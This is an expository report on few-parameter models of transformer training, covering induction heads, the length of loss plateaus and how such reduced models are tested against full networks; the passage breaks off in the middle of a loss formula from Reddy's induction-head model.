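# Few-parameter models of how transformers learn, and how well they match the full network

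## What a reduced model of transformer training is, and how one is tested

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. What it does depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A small laboratory model has thousands of them, and a commercial system can have hundreds of billions. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network predicts its data well. Because there are too many weights to follow individually, some researchers use a reduced model, a small set of equations with between two and about twenty adjustable numbers, whose training is meant to approximate that of the transformer. Each of these numbers is an effective parameter, which summarises the joint effect of many weights, such as how strongly one part of the network attends to the preceding word. The transformer being modelled is called the full network, though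 it is often small too, with two layers and an artificial task.

Transformers tend to learn in jumps. The error stays level for a long time and then drops within a short stretch of training. A reduced model has only two or three variables, so a researcher can often calculate how long the level stretch lasts and what would shorten it. Finding this out for a network with millions of variables usually requires running the training. The calculation may not hold for the full network, and researchers' checks of whether it does vary greatly in strictness.

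### Inside a transformer

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in artificial tasks, arbitrary symbols. It gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and usually its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer adds its update to the existing vector, so the vector is always the sum of its initial value and all the updates so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

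Attention heads move information between positions. Write $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head scores every position $j$ up to $i$ and turns the scores into shares with the softmax function:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weight matrix $W_Q$ produces a "query" for the position that attends, and $W_K$ produces a "key" for each position that may receive attention. The shares $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The head then adds $W_O W_V \sum_j a_{ij} h_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The weight matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and where in the stream the copy goes. Ordinary transformers also have multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Many theoretical studies leave these out and use an attention-only transformer.

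One number can replace a pair of matrices. Suppose a head gives a score of $\beta$ to the one useful token among 100 and a score of zero to the rest. The useful token receives a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 99)$ of the head's attention, which is 1% at $\beta = 0$, 7% at $\beta = 2$, 60% at $\beta = 5$ and 97% at $\beta = 8$. The matrices may have thousands of entries, but if they only raise that one score, $\beta$ completely describes the head's attention.

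### Loss, gradient flow and plateaus

The loss measures how badly the network predicts. For next-token prediction it is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct token, so a network that splits its guess evenly between two candidates has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving all weights, written together as $\theta$, a small step in the direction of steepest descent:

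$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Theorists usually simplify this rule in two ways. First, they mostly replace the loss on a small random batch of examples, which is what each step uses in practice, with the population loss $L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x[\ell(\theta; x)]$. This is the average over the whole data distribution, so it has no sampling noise. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher*, concede that this amounts to an infinite training set, which is never available in practice, but defend it because it makes a rigorous analysis of the whole training path much easier. Second, theorists use gradient flow, which lets the step size $\eta$ shrink towards zero and turns the rule into a differential equation, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Both simplifications remove randomness from training,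 which can matter when a run is close to the border between two outcomes.

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes before it drops. The usual explanation is a saddle point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. The smallest example has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$. Gradient flow gives $da/dt = b(1-ab)$ and $db/dt = a(1-ab)$. At $a = b = 0$ both derivatives are zero, so the parameters stay there, even though the loss is ½ and its minimum is zero. Near that point, each parameter grows at a rate roughly equal to the other's value, so both grow slowly while they are tiny.

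A plateau in training need not occur at an exact saddle point. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, analysed a plateau where the simplest calculation gives a saddle point but a more careful one finds a slight slope. The slope explains why training always leaves the plateau on the same side.

### The induction head

Much of the work on reduced models concerns a single circuit, meaning a group of components that carry out one function together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it across 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic. An induction head continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley". It works as follows:

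1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before, which is A, and copies information about A into B's residual stream. The vector at that position now encodes both B and the fact that A preceded it.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer forms a query from A and compares it with keys that come from the copied information. The key at B matches, because B carries the record of an A before it.
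3. The later head therefore attends to B and copies B into the output.

One layer is not enough, because a head computes its score from the vectors at the two positions it compares, and B's vector contains nothing about the preceding token until that information is copied into it.

The steps suggest three effective parameters. The previous-token strength is how sharply the earlier head attends one position back, the matching strength is how much a match raises the later head's score, and the readout strength is how strongly the retrieved token affects the prediction. Papers use various Greek letters for these, but this report uses the plain names throughout.

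In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, since a network that uses context should predict later tokens better. The difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed over the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

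Two further experiments make coincidence less likely. In the first, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which removes the need for a separate copying head. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In the second, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning. They did not remove heads from large models, and they describe their evidence for those models as mainly correlational. A reduced model of the induction head therefore describes something that small networks certainly rely on, but it is less clear how much of a large language model's in-context learning it covers.

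### Four routes to a reduction

The most direct way to build a reduced model is to take a mechanism already found in trained networks and write it down with one adjustable number per step. Gautam Reddy's three-parameter model of the induction head, from 2023, is the standard example. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, call it phenomenological because it sets the attention scores by hand and does not derive the form of the weights from gradient descent. The approach is quick and easy to interpret, but it builds the finished circuit into the equations. The model can therefore predict when that circuit forms, but it cannot form a different one.

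A stricter method uses symmetry. Suppose that rotating all token vectors does not change the data distribution. The average gradient must then keep its form under the rotation. For a block $G$ of the gradient, this can mean that $E G E^\top = G$ for every orthogonal matrix $E$ (a rotation or reflection). Only multiples of the identity, $G = gI$, satisfy this. A block with a million entries then changes along a single direction, so one effective parameter describes it exactly. Weights that start in such a form keep it throughout training, and the set of such weights is an invariant subspace. Muşat and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to confine a two-layer transformer to a handful of dimensions.

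However, the proof requires demanding conditions, including population loss, highly regular data and a start inside the subspace. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to a broader class of tasks. They prove that training which begins in the subspace stays there, but acknowledge that they have only experimental evidence that training from other starting points moves towards it. This second property is the one that matters for real networks, because they start from random weights.

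Other reductions are approximate. A weight matrix that grows from very small values often grows mainly along one direction at first, so that $W \approx s\,uv^\top$ with fixed vectors $u$ and $v$. This low-rank assumption leaves only the number $s$ to track. When a head spreads its attention over hundreds of irrelevant tokens, a theorist can also replace their separate contributions with the mean, which is accurate if there are many of them and they behave alike. Neither approximation is exact in general, so the error has to be checked against the full network.

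It is also possible to ignore what goes on inside a circuit and model only the competition between whole circuits. Gibson and colleagues write the network's prediction as a mixture of two,

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

where $\vartheta$ rises when circuit $a$ predicts better than circuit $b$. The gradient that reaches $a$ carries the factor $\vartheta$ and the gradient that reaches $b$ carries $1-\vartheta$, so whichever circuit is ahead early on also learns faster from then on. It can win even if the other would have been more accurate in the end. A model at this level can address which of two solutions a network ends up with. It needs the formation speed of each circuit as an input.

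Many theory papers reduce the model before any of these arguments begin. Zhang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to imitate a simple target function and found that nearly all the change in its weights was in one block of the value matrix and one block of the combined key and query matrix. They then fixed the other blocks at zero and proved their theorems for the remaining two, a practice they describe as widely adopted. Their pictures of the trained weights support this choice for their task. But a block that ends up near zero on one task may affect the output on another, and the final weights don't show whether a block changed in the middle of training and then changed back.

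The same goes for merging $W_K^\top W_Q$ into a single matrix, which Zhang and colleagues say almost all theoretical studies of transformer optimisation do. With separate matrices, the gradient of each contains the other as a factor, as with $a$ and $b$ in the example above. A merged matrix does not have this source of delay, so a theory that uses one may predict the right circuit but the wrong plateau length.

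Musat and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier theoretical work trains one component at a time and freezes the rest, so it cannot show how components influence each other as they grow.

### Five tests against the full network

The tests below run from weakest to strongest, by how hard it would be for a wrong model to pass.

A **curve match** tests whether the reduced model shows the same plateaus and drops as the full network. Nearly every paper reports one, but it proves little because so many systems produce that shape. For instance, extending the earlier example to three numbers gives the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. If all three start at 0.01, each grows at the rate $u^2(1-u^3)$, where $u$ is their common value. They take about 90 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, while the loss falls from 0.500 to 0.499. In about 10 more units, they reach 0.9 and the loss falls below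 0.04. The plotted loss looks very like the sudden formation of an induction head, even though the equation contains no attention, tokens or layers.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a vector version of this toy model to show that the loss curve alone is not enough to distinguish two interacting parts from three. When all three factors learn, the loss has a plateau and then a drop. If one factor is held at its final value from the start, learning is faster but the curve keeps that shape. The plateau disappears only when two factors are held fixed, leaving a smooth exponential decline.

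They then did the same to a real network, a two-layer attention-only transformer that had to label an image from two labelled examples in its context. Its loss first levelled off at $\log 2$, where the network was guessing between the two labels. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start barely changed the loss curve. Supplying the entire output of the first layer shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation and left only the copying to be learned, the plateau disappeared. Singh and colleagues conclude that the first layer, the matching and the copying interact. Intervening in training gave good support for a model with three strengths, which comparing loss curves would not have done.

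In a **restriction test**, the researcher trains the full network but lets only the effective parameters change, holds every other direction fixed, and checks whether the network still learns in the same way. Muşat and colleagues did this in 2025 with the three directions that make up an induction head and got a very similar loss curve, with the drop slightly earlier. A pass means the chosen directions are sufficient, but an unrestricted network may not rely on them alone. A restricted network can also reach the same solution at a different time. Singh and colleagues trained their network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on, for each head in turn. Every head could learn the task alone, but later than the complete network did. The order also differed, as the head that came second in the complete network was among the slowest by itself.

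In a **scaling test**, the reduced model has to predict how emergence time, the training time until a circuit or ability passes a set threshold, changes with context length or with the data. This test can distinguish between models that match a training curve equally well. In the setting of Muşat and colleagues, the time for an induction head to form grows with the square of the number of examples in the context, so doubling that number quadruples the time. For a related circuit on a different task, Gibson and colleagues derive a time proportional to $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$, so going from 512 to 1,024 tokens multiplies the time by only 1.8. Each group confirmed its own law by experiment. The two results do not conflict, since the tasks and loss functions differ, but neither formula could pass the test in the other's setting. Gibson and colleagues also report that their law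 carries over to a standard transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and simple positional biases, but that more elaborate optimisers and position encodings introduce effects outside the theory.

An **intervention test** changes something in the data or the training and checks whether the reduced model and the full network respond in the same way. It is harder to pass by luck, since the change can be one that nobody had in mind when fitting the model. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a fixed number of random processes. With few processes the network memorised them, and above a threshold of about 94 it formed an induction head that also worked on new ones. If the threshold comes from a race between these two circuits, slowing the induction head or speeding up memorisation should raise it. Weakening the gradient on previous-token attention roughly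 doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of the process behind each sequence raised it about tenfold. The race model correctly predicts the direction of both changes, though direction is easier to predict than size.

Singh and colleagues' results provide a more detailed test of the same kind. In their network, more image classes slowed the matching but not the copying, while more labels slowed only the copying. A model with separate matching and readout strengths should reproduce this pattern.

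An **outcome test** is the most demanding, because the reduced model must predict which runs succeed, which fail and which reach a different solution. Close to the border at 94 processes, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seed. Some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, with little in between, so a curve averaged over these runs would describe none of them.

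The 2026 experiments of Musat and colleagues on a transformer with three layers and one head per layer illustrate what such a prediction requires. An induction head needs two heads in different layers, so it can form in any of three pairs of layers in this network, and the initial weights determine which pair the network uses. The network used the circuit in layers 2 and 3 when that circuit had the largest initial weights. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 did better when a weight in a competing circuit started out large, apparently because the circuits help and hinder one another as they grow.

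## Two variables that set the length of a loss plateau

Many tasks require a transformer to find the relevant token in its input and compute the right output from it. Early in training it can do neither, and each is hard to learn without the other. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) modeled this problem with two variables. They studied sparse attention, where a head concentrates on one or a few tokens, because abilities that rely on it, such as the induction head's, often appear suddenly.

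In their task, each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries each. The correct output is $W^* x_T$, a fixed matrix times the last vector, so the other $T-1$ vectors are irrelevant. The model is a stripped-down attention layer:

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}(a)_t$$

Here each position has a score $a_t$ that training adjusts directly, whereas a real head would compute its scores from queries and keys. With $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, the layer has 512 scores and 4,096 weights.

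### From 4,608 numbers to two

The reduction assumes gradient flow on the population loss, which is half the mean squared error, and starts all scores and weights at zero. The irrelevant tokens all have the same distribution, so their scores receive identical gradients and stay equal. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, which leaves one number for the whole attention pattern, the gap $\Delta a = a_T - a_t$ between the relevant position and any other. The gradient for $W$ is a combination of $W$ and $W^*$. A matrix that starts at zero therefore moves along the line through $W^*$ and never leaves it, and its position on that line is the projection

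$$w = \frac{\langle W^*, W\rangle}{\lVert W^*\rVert}$$

where the angle brackets mean that corresponding entries are multiplied and added up. If the columns of $W^*$ have length one, $w$ ends at $\sqrt{d}$.

Write $\alpha = 1/(1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta a})$ for the share of attention on the relevant token. The two variables then obey

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha(\sqrt d - \alpha w) - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 w}{T-1}\right]$$

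$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left[(\sqrt d - \alpha w) + \frac{(1-\alpha)w}{T-1}\right]$$

In each square bracket the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the noise of the others.

At the start, the relevant token gets $1/T$ of the attention, so the gradient on $w$ is $T$ times weaker than it would be with perfect attention. The gap $\Delta a$ has no gradient, because the right-hand side of its equation has a factor of $w$, which is still zero. Attending to the right token can't lower the loss while the weights that act on that token are zero. Training therefore begins with a slow rise in $w$. This gives $\Delta a$ a gradient, so the attention share grows, which makes $w$ grow faster. This feedback resembles the two-parameter example $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, except that the starting point is not an exact saddle, because uniform attention gives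 the relevant token enough weight for $w$ to have a nonzero gradient.

### How long the plateau lasts

Close to the start, Zucchet and colleagues replace the equations with linear ones. For large $T$ and $d$ these are

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

with the solution $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$. When $\lambda t = 0.1$, $w$ has reached 0.1 and $\Delta a$ only 0.005, so the weights clearly move first. Inserting the solution into the loss gives the time until it has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$:

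$$T_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

Zucchet and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.8$ in their simulations. With $d = 64$, the formula gives about 8,300 units of time for $T = 256$ and 18,000 for $T = 512$. Doubling the sequence length slightly more than doubles the plateau. Since only $d$ is under the root, the dimension must increase fourfold to have the same effect.

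The absolute times are too long, however. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations, $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, gives about 2,800 and 5,600. The linear equations let attention grow in proportion to $1 + \Delta a$, whereas softmax makes it grow like $e^{\Delta a}$ as long as it is small. Keeping the exponential and dropping only the terms that are negligible on the plateau gives

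$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda e^{\Delta a}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w e^{\Delta a}$$

Dividing one equation by the other yields $\Delta a = w^2/2$, and the plateau then ends after

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\sqrt d\,T \approx 1.25\sqrt d\,T$$

This comes to about 5,100 for $T = 512$, close to the fitted value, and no longer contains the logarithm. The linear formula has the right dependence on $\sqrt d\,T$ but predicts the timing of the drop poorly.

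Zucchet and colleagues also tested the toy layer in a setting that violates most of the assumptions. They drew $W$ and $W^*$ at random, set $T = d = 256$ and trained on batches of 32 examples. Across five random seeds, the loss, the attention share and the projection $w$ stayed close to the two-variable solution.

### The law in a transformer

This agreement concerns a layer that Zucchet and colleagues designed for the purpose. For a stricter test, they trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, and removed layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between components. The relevant token now appeared at a random position, marked by an extra input feature, so the network had to find it by content.

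The loss again stayed level and then dropped sharply. The number of steps until it reached a fifth of its initial value followed a power law in $d$ and $T$, but the exponents differed from the predicted ones.

| Model | Optimiser | Exponent of $d$ | Exponent of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable theory | Gradient flow | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toy layer, simulated | Gradient flow | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 4 heads | Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
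| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 |

In the larger transformer, doubling the sequence length made the plateau 1.7 times as long, where the theory predicts 2 times. Doubling the dimension made it 2.4 times as long, where the theory predicts 1.4 times. Dimension therefore had the larger effect, contrary to the theory.

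The optimiser explains part of the gap. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the exponent of $T$ returned to about 1, though training took up to almost a hundred times as long on the hardest versions. The exponent also depends on the task, falling from 0.58 to 0.29 when Zucchet and colleagues kept the relevant token at a fixed position. But none of their variations brought the exponent of $d$ below 1.2. The two-variable model correctly predicts the direction of both effects but not their size.

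### Repeated data

The plateau depends on how weak the first signal is, so strengthening that signal should shorten it. Zucchet and colleagues studied two kinds of repetition. In the first, the relevant token appears $B$ times in the same sequence. Uniform attention then gives the copies a combined share of $B/T$, and the plateau becomes proportional to $\sqrt d\,T/B$. The simulated toy layer matched this scaling almost exactly. In the two-layer transformer, the plateau shrank as $B^{-0.80}$, so four copies made it about a third as long.

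In the second kind, the relevant token is the same special vector in a fraction $p$ of all training sequences. The weights for this direction learn faster than the rest, so the reduced model needs a third variable. The plateau length becomes proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $p = 0.1$, repetition shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.2 for $d = 64$ and 1.8 for $d = 256$. Learning one direction well is enough to shift attention towards the right position, which then helps the model learn the other directions. The plateau is therefore shorter even on test data without the repeated vector. In the transformer, no power law fitted the results, but repetition still sped up learning and helped more at larger $d$.

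A harder test was associative recall, in which the network reads a list of key–value pairs and then a key from the list, and must output the matching value. This requires an induction head, whose two attention layers both have to become sparse. Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer. The jump in accuracy came up to four times earlier when the queried key was repeated within the context, and up to twice as early when some keys were drawn more often across the training data. Both results were measured on data without repetition. Too much repetition caused the network to learn a shortcut, such as choosing the most frequent value in the context, which fails when nothing repeats. The two-variable model can't reproduce this failure because its only solution is the correct one.

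The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, whereas one sparse attention pattern should give an exponent of about 1. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each of the two attention layers contributes its own factor. This would fit the quadratic law that Muşat and colleagues derive for induction heads.

### When an easier rule comes first

In the regression task there is nothing else to learn during the plateau. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed a task with an easy part and a hard part. The inputs are sequences of $L$ random numbers, and the network has two outputs. The first should equal the number two places before the last one, a simple 4-gram rule that uses only the latest three tokens. The second should equal the output of an induction head, which averages earlier numbers and gives most weight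 to those whose predecessor matches the final number. A ratio $r$ sets how much the 4-gram part counts relative to the induction part.

Wang and colleagues use a two-layer network with one head in the first layer and two in the second. They fix most matrix entries in advance, which leaves six trainable parameters, and train the layers one after the other. In the first stage, only the previous-token strength changes. It grows without limit, so the first layer ends up attending exactly one position back. The second stage has five parameters, but the query and key weights of the induction head start equal and stay equal, so four suffice. The 4-gram head has a position parameter and a readout strength, and the induction head has a readout strength and the shared query–key weight $u$. The matching strength is $u^2$.

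Wang and colleagues prove that the 4-gram loss falls by at least 99% within a constant time, while the induction loss keeps at least 99% of its initial value. A plateau follows, with a length proportional to

$$\frac{(1+r)^2\,L\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{k}$$

for long sequences and small $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the initial value of all parameters and $k$ is the matching strength in the target. Lowering $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the plateau, as does doubling $L$. Raising $r$ from 1 to 3 quadruples it.

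The logarithm comes from the product of query and key. Because the score contains $u^2$, the gradient on $u$ is proportional to $u$, so $u$ grows exponentially from a tiny value. The position parameter enters its score directly, so it moves at full speed from the start. The factor $(1+r)^2L$ arises because the induction part makes up only a small share of the initial loss, so its gradients are weak.

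This network would stay stuck if its weights started at exactly zero, whereas the regression model of Zucchet and colleagues moves away from zero by itself. The initial scale of the weights can therefore set the plateau length in this network but be irrelevant in the regression model.

Wang and colleagues' simulations, with $L = 40$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, showed the predicted phases, and replacing the Gaussian inputs with random signs changed little. In a version with 100-dimensional parameters, gradient descent was still on the plateau when the run ended. Adam got past it, but its loss had several plateaus. Wang and colleagues also trained an unsimplified transformer with two layers and two heads per layer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, updating both layers together. The position parameters grew first, the query and key weights grew slowly and roughly exponentially, and the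 loss left its plateau as those weights grew. These curves resemble the predicted ones, but the experiment used a single initial scale and context length, so it does not test the formula for the plateau. The growth of all query and key weights together is also only indirect evidence of an induction head.

### Whether attention always comes last

In both reduced models, the attention that selects the relevant token is learned late, after the output weights in the regression task and after the 4-gram rule in the mixed task. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained the two layers separately and in different orders to test whether the output weights have to be learned before attention.

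Han and Ghoshdastidar's main task is to decide whether a word contains one particular symbol from an alphabet of $d$. Words can have any length, and the learner isn't told which symbol counts. The transformer has one head, with one attention score and one output weight per symbol. They prove that training only the attention scores or only the output weights leaves the loss above a fixed level for at least one symbol. The same happens if attention starts uniform and gets a single gradient step before the output weights are fully trained, whatever the size of that step. Taking one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then training the output weights further brings the loss as low as desired for every symbol.

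The reason is the same as in the two-variable equations. The gradient on the attention scores depends on differences between the output weights, so it contains no information about the target symbol until that symbol's output weight differs from the others. When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together, the output weights also separated first. The weight on the target symbol then rose above its final value and fell back as attention saturated. The variable $w$ does the same after the plateau, because it compensates for attention that is still below one.

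Han and Ghoshdastidar then compared the training orders on six tasks with 50 random seeds each. Joint training solved all six. Output-first training matched it on five, including a regression task similar to that of Zucchet and colleagues and a simplified in-context task in which the first attention layer was already in place. On the in-context task, output-first training reached an accuracy of 1.00, while attention-first training reached 0.26.

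The exception was a task in which a word has to contain two target symbols, which requires several heads. Attention alone reached 0.94 on this task, about the same as the output-first order at 0.93, while joint training reached 0.99. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some heads favour a target symbol by chance, which gives their attention a useful gradient from the first step. On another task, about how often two letters alternate, the output weights led only briefly and attention saturated first.

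The order is therefore well supported for a single head that starts with nearly uniform attention. It may not hold in a wide network, where the early signal that a single head lacks can arise by chance. In that case, a plateau formula that assumes this order may overstate the delay.

### What two numbers leave out

The outputs of a network on a plateau have a structure that a single projection and a single gap can't represent. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax, and trained with Adam on fresh data at every step.

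They first confirmed that attention is the bottleneck. The share of total attention on the correct pairs of positions rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they supplied the trained attention weights and embeddings from the start, the rest of the network learned quickly and without a plateau. Supplying the trained MLP still left a substantial plateau.

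The two-variable equations imply a similar asymmetry. With $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, fixing $\alpha$ at 1 produces a smooth decline that takes about 50 units of time. Fixing $w$ at $\sqrt d$ leaves a plateau of about 500 units, a tenth of the original length. The shapes of the loss curves agree with the experiment, but the second predicted effect seems too large, since Gopalani and Hu report little benefit from a trained MLP. The comparison is loose because the value and output matrices of their attention layer, which serve part of the function of $W$, still had to be trained.

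During the plateau, their network had already learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number, but it still failed on the sums. Networks also found partial solutions to other tasks. In multi-digit addition, the network got the leading digit (the final carry) right, and when it had to rearrange a sequence in a given order, it output the right tokens in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues' model also has a partial solution, but only because they included an easy component in the target. The regression task of Zucchet and colleagues has one output and no easier part, so its plateau shows no partial solution.

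The network also began to repeat itself early in training. The untrained network rarely repeated a token, but within about 50 steps, some 80% of output tokens were identical to the next one. The vectors from which the network computed different outputs became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. This similarity arose after the attention layer and fell again as attention improved. On a task where every output is a copy of the first number, the loss had no plateau, which suggests that constant sequences are easy for a transformer to learn. Gopalani and Hu leave open why training passes through this state.

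They found the same signs early in the training of language models. In four Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between the vectors that produce successive output tokens rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600.

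## The induction head as three nested attention steps

The two-variable model describes tasks that need a single attention step. An induction head needs two attention steps in a row and then must turn the retrieved token into a prediction. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) presents an early model of this longer chain, and several later papers build on it. The paper gives two simplified models. The first replaces a transformer's attention layers with two numbers and trains them in the same way as the original network. The second is a formula that expresses the loss in terms of three numbers and explains why the loss drops suddenly.

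### A task that memory or context can solve

The network reads eight item-label pairs and then a target item, whose label it has to give. Each item is a noisy copy of one of $K$ class vectors, and each class has one of 32 labels. At least one item in the context belongs to the target's class, so the network can either memorise the label of every class or find the matching item in the context and copy the label that follows it, as an induction head does. To distinguish these strategies, Reddy tested for copying with new classes that had random labels, which the network could not have memorised, and for memorisation with sequences that almost never contained the target's class.

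The full network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP classifier. Reddy trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent, used six random seeds per experiment and varied four properties of the data: the number of classes, the noise within a class, the skew of the class frequencies and burstiness. Burstiness is the number of items in a sequence that come from the same class. Natural text is bursty, since a rare name that occurs once will probably occur again soon.

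Higher burstiness, more classes and more noise all favoured the induction head over memorisation. When the frequency of the $k$-th most common class was proportional to $1/k$, roughly as for words in a language, the network both memorised the most common classes and learned to use the context. The small network thus reproduces dependencies on the data that earlier work had found in a 12-layer transformer. Reddy suggested that the two solutions develop independently at different speeds, and that whichever first reduces the loss to near zero stops the other from developing. Later models of competition between memorising and generalising use this idea.

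### What changes at the drop

For a closer look at the induction head, Reddy added training sequences with new classes and random labels, which the network can solve only from the context. Accuracy on such sequences rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. Over the same period, Reddy tracked four progress measures, each an average over 1,000 test sequences:

- the attention of each token to the one before it, in the first layer
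- the attention of the target to the correct label, in the second layer
- the attention of the target to all context labels together, in the second layer
- the probability that the network answers with a label from the context.

Previous-token attention and attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump. Before the jump, the target gradually shifted its attention to the labels as a group, and the network learned to answer with one of the eight labels in the context. This raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 without any matching.

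The measures alone can't show whether the slow phase causes the jump or only comes before it, so Reddy built a network in which each part could be switched off.

### Two numbers in place of the attention layers

In this reduced network, every token $i$ has a content vector $c_i$ and an empty buffer $b_i$. The first layer fills the buffers and the second retrieves a vector $o$ for the target, which has content $c_q$:

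$$b_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{p\,\delta_{j,i-1}}\, c_j}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{p\,\delta_{k,i-1}}}, \qquad o = \frac{\sum_j e^{m\, b_j \cdot c_q}\, c_j}{\sum_k e^{m\, b_k \cdot c_q}}$$

The symbol $\delta_{j,i-1}$ is 1 if $j$ is the position just before $i$ and 0 otherwise. The previous-token strength $p$ and the matching strength $m$ replace about 98,000 attention weights. The classifier, which receives $c_q$ and $o$, is still a full MLP with tens of thousands of weights, so the name "two-parameter model" applies only to the attention layers.

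Reddy's first version of the model had a third parameter, which raised the target's attention to every label token regardless of content. This version showed the same abrupt jump as the full network, but after a shorter slow phase. The jump remained when Reddy fixed this parameter at zero, so attention to the labels as a group is not necessary for the induction head to form. Reddy then dropped the parameter.

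The remaining two-parameter network responded to burstiness, the number of classes, noise and skew in the same way as the full network. This intervention test is better than matching a single loss curve because the reduced network had to reproduce the balance between memory and context for each kind of data. However, memorisation takes place in the classifier, which is almost as complex in the reduced network as in the original. The test therefore supports the two attention parameters but does not show that a small model can describe memorisation. The equations also build in a separate buffer and a perfect copy of the preceding token, both of which a real transformer has to learn.

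### Why the loss falls off a cliff

The other reduction describes the classifier with a single number as well. The readout strength $r$ measures how much more strongly the classifier's vector for a label responds to that label than to any other. Suppose there are $M$ labels in total and $N$ pairs in the context, one of which matches the target. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

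$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,r, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,r, \qquad y = m\,a, \qquad a = \frac{e^p}{e^p + N}$$

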